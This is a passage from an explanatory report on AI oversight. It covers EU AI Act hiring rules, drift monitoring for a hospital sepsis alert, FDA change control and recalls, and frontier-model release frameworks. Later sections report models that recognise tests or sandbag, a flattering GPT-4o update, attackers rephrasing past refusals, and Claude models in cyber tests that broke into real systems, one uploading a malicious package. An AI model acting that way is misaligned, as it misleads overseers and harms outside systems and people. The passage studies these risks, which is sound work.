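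One argument against the delay is that the people the Act is meant to protect must wait longer for its protection. For 16 more months, employers can use hiring tools that nobody has had to test for bias under the Act, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. Some tools will remain exempt after December 2027, because the Act generally doesn't cover systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. One sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A company with a weak hiring tool therefore has a reason to release it by 1 December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

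Postponement also sets an awkward precedent, because companies help to write the standards, and those that would prefer a later law have less reason to hurry if late standards delay it. The final text limits this problem by setting fixed dates, whereas the Commission had proposed linking the dates to the availability of standards. If the remaining drafts are late again, the obligations will still apply unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

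The delay was easier to justify for biometric systems and regulated products, which depend on outside assessors, than for hiring tools, whose makers assess their own products. They don't need a European standard to keep logs, warn employers about untested languages or compare scores for men and women. The EU could have applied those duties in 2026 and postponed the rest. It could also have ended the exemption for older hiring tools on a fixed date, as it did for systems used by public authorities.

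## Reassessing a system after it or its surroundings change

A provider signs its declaration of conformity for one version of a system, after testing it on data from one period. The system may then stay in use for years while the patients, staff and software around it change. Providers plan some of these changes and can retest the system before making them. Others happen gradually and without notice, so someone has to keep measuring the system's performance while it is in use.

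### Why an approval ages

The people a system serves may change. If a hospital opens a cancer unit, more of its patients will have abnormal blood counts for reasons other than infection, and a sepsis alert may wrongly flag many of them.

Using a system can also change the data it receives. Once job applicants learn that software ranks their résumés, many will copy phrases from the advertisement, and those phrases will no longer distinguish good candidates. A sepsis model's alerts can lead to treatment that prevents sepsis. If the provider then retrains the model on those patients' records, the model may learn that similar patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

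The provider may also update the model, or a supplier may replace a component, such as a laboratory analyser or the language model inside a hiring tool. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a medical model's performance can decline for months before anyone notices.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in what they predict

Let x stand for a patient's readings and y for whether the patient has sepsis. The probability of meeting a particular combination of the two is:

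P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how common those readings are, and P(y | x) is the probability of sepsis in a patient who has them. If the hospital admits more elderly patients, P(x) changes, which engineers call data drift or covariate shift. If a new infection causes sepsis without the usual fever, P(y | x) changes, which they call concept drift.

Data drift and concept drift call for different remedies. Data drift does little harm if the model works equally well for every kind of patient. If it doesn't, the provider can often fix the problem by collecting more data on the groups the model handles badly. After concept drift, the old records are misleading, so the provider needs new outcome data to retrain the model.

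A hospital can estimate how much of a decline in an alert's performance comes from a change in its mix of patients. Suppose an alert catches 70% of sepsis cases in patients under 65 and 50% in older ones. With half the cases in each group, it catches 60% overall. If older patients come to make up 70% of cases, it should catch 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%. If the hospital measures 48%, the new age mix explains 4 points of the 12-point drop, and something else explains the other 8.

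### A monitoring loop for a sepsis alert

For each prediction, the hospital needs to log the inputs as the model received them, the score, the model version, the alert threshold, whether an alert appeared and what staff did next. It also needs to add the true outcome once it is known. These signals arrive at different times, and different people can act on them.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can reveal | Who should act first |
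|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible inputs | Within minutes | A broken data feed | IT staff |
| The mix of inputs and scores | Within days | Different patients, or a change in how staff record data | The data team |
| Alerts per day, and the share staff act on | Within days | Too many alerts, or staff who ignore them | Ward managers |
| Sensitivity and precision | After weeks or months | A real loss of accuracy | A senior clinician who can switch the alerts off |

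Only the last row measures what the hospital cares about, and it takes the longest. It also requires someone to look for sepsis among patients who had no alert, because a hospital that reviews only its alerts will never find the cases the system missed. Employers have a harder problem, because they may need a year to find out whether a new employee is any good, and they never find out how good the rejected applicants would have been.

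An alarm rule has to balance false alarms against delay. A hospital with 200 encounters a day and MetroHealth's rate of sepsis has about 108 cases a month. An alert with 60% sensitivity should catch about 65 of them. The number caught each month varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(108 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5. If the hospital investigates whenever the number is 54 or lower, it will have a false alarm about once every four years.

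If sensitivity falls to 50%, this rule takes about two months on average to raise an alarm. If it falls to 55%, the rule takes nearly six months, and by then the alert will have missed about 30 more patients than it should have. A running total of the monthly shortfalls, known as a CUSUM chart, usually detects small, lasting declines sooner.

To find the cause, the hospital should first check the data feed, since a fault there is common and easy to fix, then the mix of patients, and then the relation between readings and sepsis. Depending on the cause, it can repair the feed, change the threshold, ask the provider to retrain the model, or switch the alerts off. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a nonprofit, urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. They should do this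 before they buy the device, because a committee that first meets after an alarm may spend weeks deciding whether it has the authority to act.

### The population stability index

Data teams often summarise a change in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the values into bands and compare each band's share of recent cases, a_i, with its share in a reference period, e_i:

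PSI = Σ(a_i − e_i) ln(a_i/e_i)

Suppose 50% of patients used to be under 65, and now 70% are. The younger band contributes (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.067, and the older band contributes (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102, so the PSI is about 0.17. No band can contribute a negative amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The PSI is therefore zero only if every share is unchanged.

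By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large one. But these cut-offs don't account for the number of cases. With ten bands and a large reference set, 100 recent patients will produce an average PSI of about 9/100, or 0.09, even if nothing has changed. A small ward that checks every week will therefore get many false alarms. The formula also divides by zero if a band was empty in the reference period, so analysts merge such bands or add a small number to each.

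The more serious limitation is that the formula contains no outcomes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have high scores and trigger alerts, and the other 500 have low scores. Here is how the results might change after the new infection arrives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high / low scores | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Sepsis cases with high / low scores | 50 / 5 | 25 / 30 |
| Sensitivity | 50/55 = 91% | 25/55 = 45% |
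| Precision | 50/500 = 10% | 25/500 = 5% |
| PSI of the scores, compared with before | | 0 |

The alert now misses more than half the cases, yet PSI has not changed. PSI can also miss a change in the inputs themselves if the team calculates it for one input at a time. For example, half the patients might be elderly, and half might take a drug that slows the heart. Both shares can stay at 50% even if the drug was once equally common at all ages and is now taken only by the elderly. PSI is still useful as an early warning because it doesn't require outcome data, but a low value is not evidence that the model is still accurate.

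### How US regulators clear AI-enabled devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,600 in December. These counts leave out some software that hospitals rely on, because Congress excluded certain tools that advise clinicians and let them review the basis for the advice.

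Most of the devices reached the market through the 510(k) process, which is for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The process does not require a new trial on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

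A 510(k) clearance applies to a device at one point in time, on the assumption that the device will stay largely the same. A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process works better for a hip implant than for a model that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months.

### Approving changes in advance

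In 2019, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their applications, and Congress wrote this into law in 2022. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding.

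The plan has three parts, which the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance describes in detail. A description of modifications lists the specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

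One of the FDA's examples is software that warns of instability in intensive care patients. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, and has to show that sensitivity has not fallen by more than a set margin. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 points. The whole confidence interval for the new version's sensitivity then has to be above 87%. If the new version catches 360 of 400 episodes, the interval starts at 87.1% and it passes. Catching 270 of 300 is also a sensitivity of 90%, but the new version would fail because the interval would start at 86.6%.

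If a new version fails for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer has to record the failure and may not release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable for a corrupted file, but a manufacturer that keeps finding such causes could retest until the version passes by chance. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for rolling back an update.

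The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update is allowed to be 3 points worse than the version before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75% without failing any test.

A change outside the plan usually needs a new application, even if it improves the software. In the FDA's example, retraining unexpectedly lets the software predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise this ability under the plan, because the FDA never reviewed a method for testing predictions.

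A change control plan is a good way to handle changes that the manufacturer makes, but it does much less to address changes in the hospital. A manufacturer can name drift as a trigger for retraining, and the FDA anticipates that the manufacturer will monitor the device, but the details depend on the plan.

### What became of the FDA's 2025 request for comment

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. It was interested in managing performance drift, "such as detecting changes in input and output" (quoted in Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Those checks are quick, but like PSI, they can miss a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes.

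Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service mentioned the request in its June 2026 summary but no resulting guidance. Congress has ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after deployment. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that includes questions about monitoring. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In November, ECRI said it would work with the FDA on a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment and was looking for hospitals to help develop it.

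None of these steps requires a manufacturer to measure its device's accuracy at each hospital. Manufacturers must report adverse events, but a missed case of sepsis can easily look like the ordinary course of the illness, so it may not occur to anyone to report the software.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are one of the few public records of what happens to medical devices after clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

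Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The researchers estimate that 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year and 8.2% within five years, so the first-year risk is nearly three times the yearly average over the next four years. This suggests that many of the faults were present at clearance and did not develop through drift.

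Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty. Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on past data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found more recalls among devices that lacked information about clinical studies. Their 903 devices probably overlap heavily with the 950, so their finding is only partly independent support.

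The link is plausible, since a clinical test can expose faults before release. But these studies cannot show that validation prevents recalls, because manufacturers that test more may also be more careful in other ways. Some manufacturers may have run tests they did not report publicly.

The recall counts also need careful interpretation. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall and a device, so one fault that affects five devices counts five times. A US recall can be either a software correction or a withdrawal, and the fault may be in a cable or battery rather than the model. A spokesperson for the health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

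A recall happens only after someone notices a problem, so a model that slowly gets worse at a hospital that does not monitor it will not be recalled. A device with no recalls may be reliable, hardly used, or unmonitored. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may explain this, but these companies may also sell more units and have better systems for collecting complaints.

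### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea to the FDA's change control plan. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented do not count, including those in a system that keeps learning after release. EU guidance on product rules lets a provider skip tests of anything the change does not affect.

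The main difference is who approves the plan. In the US, the FDA reviews it. In the EU, the provider of a hiring tool does its own conformity assessment, so it also decides which later changes its plan covers. A provider that writes "we may update the model to improve performance" could try to claim that the plan covers almost any change.

The line between a routine update and a substantial modification is also unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives several borderline cases. A retailer might retrain its hiring tool on the past year's applications, which slightly changes how the tool treats different groups. Or the retailer might lower the cut-off for its shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without altering any code. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

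Schnurr wants to exempt routine updates from the rule so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. The research programme behind the paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from this exemption, but the argument is reasonable. Schnurr suggests periodic reassessment to prevent small updates from adding up to a large unreviewed change. Comparing every version with the original, as the FDA recommends, would achieve much of this with less work.

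A change to one system can also harm another, unchanged system. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital model rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second model on the ward uses that rating to decide how closely to watch them. Suppose an update to the first model cuts the share of patients it rates as high-risk from 20% to 12%. Two-fifths of the patients who used to get the ward model's most sensitive alerts no longer do. The PSI of the ratings is only 0.05, below the usual alarm threshold of 0.1. The update might be within the first provider's plan, and the second provider has changed nothing, so the hospital has to test the two models together.

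### When a supplier updates the general-purpose model

Many hiring tools now depend on a language model from another company, and that company may replace the model several times a year. Whether a replacement counts as a substantial modification of the hiring tool depends on what the tool's provider planned for and whether the change affects compliance. Schnurr treats this as an open question. In practice, the provider can answer it only by testing the tool again.

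A change too small to make a language model count as a new one could still have a large effect on a hiring tool built on it, for example by making the model stricter about gaps in employment. The rules for the model itself therefore don't determine whether the tool needs reassessing. The European Commission set relatively high thresholds, based on computing power, for when modifying a general-purpose model makes a company its provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed measuring changes in behaviour to help decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

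Suppliers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to update their documentation for new versions, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The hiring company can learn from these updates that something has changed, but not how the change affects its applicants. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The hiring company can use this agreement to get advance notice of updates and the right to stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one.

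The test should compare individual decisions as well as averages. Suppose the old and new versions each classify 850 of 1,000 test applicants correctly. If each correctly classifies 60 applicants whom the other gets wrong, 120 people get a different result even though accuracy is still 85%. Most of the 60 new errors could be rejections of qualified women, so the company also needs to repeat its comparisons between groups.

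The company's best option under the current rules is to plan for the replacement in the original conformity assessment. It would name the tests, the pass marks and the largest acceptable number of changed decisions, and promise not to switch if the new version fails. This plan would resemble the FDA's approach, but without a regulator's approval. The promise is hard to keep if the supplier retires the old version on a fixed date, so the company also needs a second supplier whose model has already passed, or a way for recruiters to work without the tool.

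## How AI companies decide to release general-purpose models

A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model depends on a release decision it had no say in, and the model's developer probably never assessed the model for hiring. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, since the same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry. The provider of a sepsis alert can list the hazards of one use and base pass marks on them, but nobody could list every hazard of a language model. The largest developers therefore concentrate on the worst outcomes. They ask what harm a malicious user could do with the model, what harm the model could do on its own, and whether their safeguards would prevent it.

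AI companies set a very high threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because the model flattered users, a fault far below that threshold, so companies need other release tests for ordinary faults.

### From capability tests to a system card

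Companies usually begin a release by testing the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. Because a high score indicates danger, a careless test makes the model look safer than it is, and the company has a commercial reason to accept the result. To guard against this, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools, and treats the score as a lower bound on the model's capability.

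The company then compares the results with a danger threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests first. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, its advisers can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds alert thresholds, meant to flag a model before it becomes dangerous.

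The final comparison still depends on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework allows it to argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that they will not get access at all. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as the success rate of hired attackers or the time staff take to block an account. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, but now calls that flawed. A model can refuse every plainly worded test question and still give dangerous help to an attacker who keeps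 rephrasing.

Testers also examine how the model itself behaves, because an agent may do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model respects warnings and restrictions, whether it avoids a planted shortcut during a hard hacking exercise, and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken.

Outside testers can find faults that the company missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a dated account of one case. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI's safeguards were the model's own refusals and separate programs, called classifiers, that screen for dangerous biology. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening.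 On 6 November, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The versions with full safeguards had always refused these requests, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weak layer. The case is good evidence that outside testing can change a model before release. It also shows how little time testers get. They had 18 days from first access to final report, including the wait for a corrected version.

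Senior company officials then decide whether to release the model. The company normally publishes a system card, a long document that describes the tests and their results. Outsiders can use the card to criticise the company's reasoning, although the company chooses what to include and can withhold details that would help attackers or competitors.

### The three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding whether to release a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most recent of the three.

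| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
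| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Room for exceptions | Firm promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones | The weaker safeguards of rival models count towards judging a risk acceptable |

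Google DeepMind requires a safety case at its critical levels, which is a strength, but outsiders cannot tell who has to be convinced by it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework relies on internal judgement. OpenAI is clearer about who decides, but its leaders appoint the advisory group and can act without it.

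All three frameworks make some allowance for competitors, though the first version of Anthropic's policy did not. In that version, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it does not.

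The argument about competitors is sound in the extreme case where a rival's equally capable model has no safeguards, because an attacker will use that model and a second one adds little danger. It is much weaker if every company has imperfect safeguards. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of five models. Together, the five models give the attacker a 41% chance of success, but the first adds only 10 percentage points and the fifth only 6.6, so each company can call its own contribution modest.

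OpenAI's exception applies only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, the company announces it, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The last condition stops a company from sinking to the level of its weakest rival, but every company could still lower its safeguards towards that level. Anthropic has a better check on the decision itself. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the risk report.

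The companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four since May 2024. Some changes fixed mistakes, and rules written in 2023 would fit today's models badly. But a threshold is less useful as a promise if the company can redefine it when a model is close to reaching it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, the top threshold in its framework. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, though the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models and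 an indefinite hold on its largest planned run. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, and OpenAI had not yet revised the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI planned to release the model but limit its strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

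OpenAI gave something up by pausing, and it deserves credit for that. But the pause covered less than the halt described in the written rule, and the company already had a Critical model while it was still working out what such a model required.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software. It published a 244-page card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. *Project Glasswing*, a guide to the card, explains that the model had reached the top of the scale on standard hacking exercises and had found previously unknown flaws in real software on its own. The flaws are stronger evidence of its ability, because exercises on which the model already earns top scores cannot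 measure how much further that ability goes.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block anything. That makes sense for this group, because a defender's request to find a flaw and write code that exploits it looks just like an attacker's. The main safeguard was the choice of partners, so its effectiveness depended on how well Anthropic vetted them and how well they protected their accounts.

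Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation supports the restriction, since attackers who know of a flaw most need a way to exploit it. The unclear gain in finding flaws is less encouraging for defenders, who need to find the ones they don't yet know about. A seven-month lead also suggests that the restriction could help for only a limited time before other models caught up.

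Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction, because none of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks. The company sensibly imposed the restriction on its own judgement, but less cautious managers could have released the same model without breaking the policy.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The Natural 20 newsletter *Mythos 5 just got released* explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners in cybersecurity and biology. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page acknowledges that people could misuse such capabilities for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Fable 5 was at least as capable as the model Anthropic had held back in April, so the case for releasing it depended on the safeguards.

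The main new safeguard sends some requests to a weaker model. Suppose 1,000 of every 10 million requests are for serious help with an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It flags 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 50 is correct. Blocking every flagged account would be unreasonable, but answering the flagged requests with a weaker model does little harm to innocent users.

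The same classifier would miss 10 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, so a persistent attacker would probably get through eventually. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days, which gives investigators a chance to spot someone who keeps trying.

### Models that recognise a test

All these decisions depend on the assumption that a model behaves in use as it did in testing. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging).

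In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, well above chance but below the human comparison group's 0.92. Newer models may be better at this. Being able to tell the two apart when asked makes it possible for a model to behave differently during tests, but does not prove that it does so.

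Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of tests. If they run 300 tests, they have a 55% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, in which case the rule of three would give them an upper limit of 1%, half the true rate.

More realistic tests would help more than extra tests of the same kind. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on a simulation of the company's own coding work, and a section on how the model reasons about being tested. To account for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework allows testers to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability instead of trusting its score. Anthropic plans to look inside its models for signs that their behaviour is misleading. None of these methods can yet rule out the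 possibility that a model has learned to tell even good simulations from real work.

### Tests that cause harm

Realistic tests can also be dangerous, because a hacking test needs a model that can hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models taking cybersecurity tests broke into real systems outside the test environment. Their instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

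The configuration error was human, but Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models apparently went wrong because they accepted that they were in a test, which is the reverse of the test-recognition problem. A developer cannot rely on a model that is careful only when it believes the stakes are real, because it will sometimes be wrong about them.

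OpenAI tightened its testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI now isolates risky work so that one breach should not give a model access to the internet. It monitors every training run and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

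Cutting a system off from the outside world makes tests safer but less like real use, so they are easier to recognise as tests. Developers will probably need strictly isolated tests for dangerous abilities and realistic tests with harmless tasks for ordinary behaviour.

### Who can stop a release

Several governments now examine these models or regulate their developers, but their powers are limited.

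| Check | What it involves | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US government testers | Tests of models to which companies give access | No |
| White House testing framework (August 2026) | Unpublished | Outsiders cannot tell |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary commitments, including internal safety teams and outside auditors | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published safety framework, whistleblower protection, and incident reports within 15 days | No |
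| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary commitments to assess and reduce severe risks, and to report to the AI Office | Not by itself, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act |

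The government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. They can bring expertise that companies lack. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra's behavior and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The testers' influence depends on whether the company is willing to act on what they find. The White House had not yet published its testing framework when CBS News covered it in September, so outsiders could not check the framework's methods.

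Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed under the Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check for. The companies choose and pay their auditors, as is usual in certification.

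The state laws make some of the companies' promises enforceable. In New York, a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is a small sum for the companies the law covers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes breaking a promise riskier, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a company that leaves itself wide discretion will rarely break its own rules.

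OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks themselves served as a foundation for these laws.

The EU has the strongest power on this list. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines and, if necessary, an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission does not approve models before release. An order issued after release would work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but would do little about one whose parameters people had already downloaded.

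### Whether governments should approve models first

As of 4 December 2026, three major proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. None had become law.

The main argument for prior approval is that the people at risk have no say in the decision. A company earns the revenue from an early release, while the victims of a cyberattack bear most of the loss. Approval would also ease the pressure from competitors, since a company could delay a release without falling behind if its rivals had to meet the same conditions. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. This position also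 suits Anthropic commercially, because large companies can afford such a system more easily than small ones, although the company recommends exempting smaller developers.

Opponents of regulatory approval point out that delaying a model can harm people. A model that helps attackers may also help a hospital fix its software, and keeping it from both does not obviously make the hospital safer. Domestic approval would not stop people from downloading a capable model developed abroad. Reviews might also fall behind releases. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so a regulator that needed three months for each model would still have been reviewing the first when the second was ready. If it hurried, it might accept the company's own results, and its approval would then give the public unwarranted confidence.

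These are good reasons to require approval only for models near a danger threshold, and to let a regulator authorise routine updates in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. They are weaker reasons for leaving release decisions about the most dangerous models entirely to their developers. A rule that covers only release would not address the testing incidents, because a model can break into other people's systems while its developer is still testing it. A regulator would therefore also need powers over testing and internal use.
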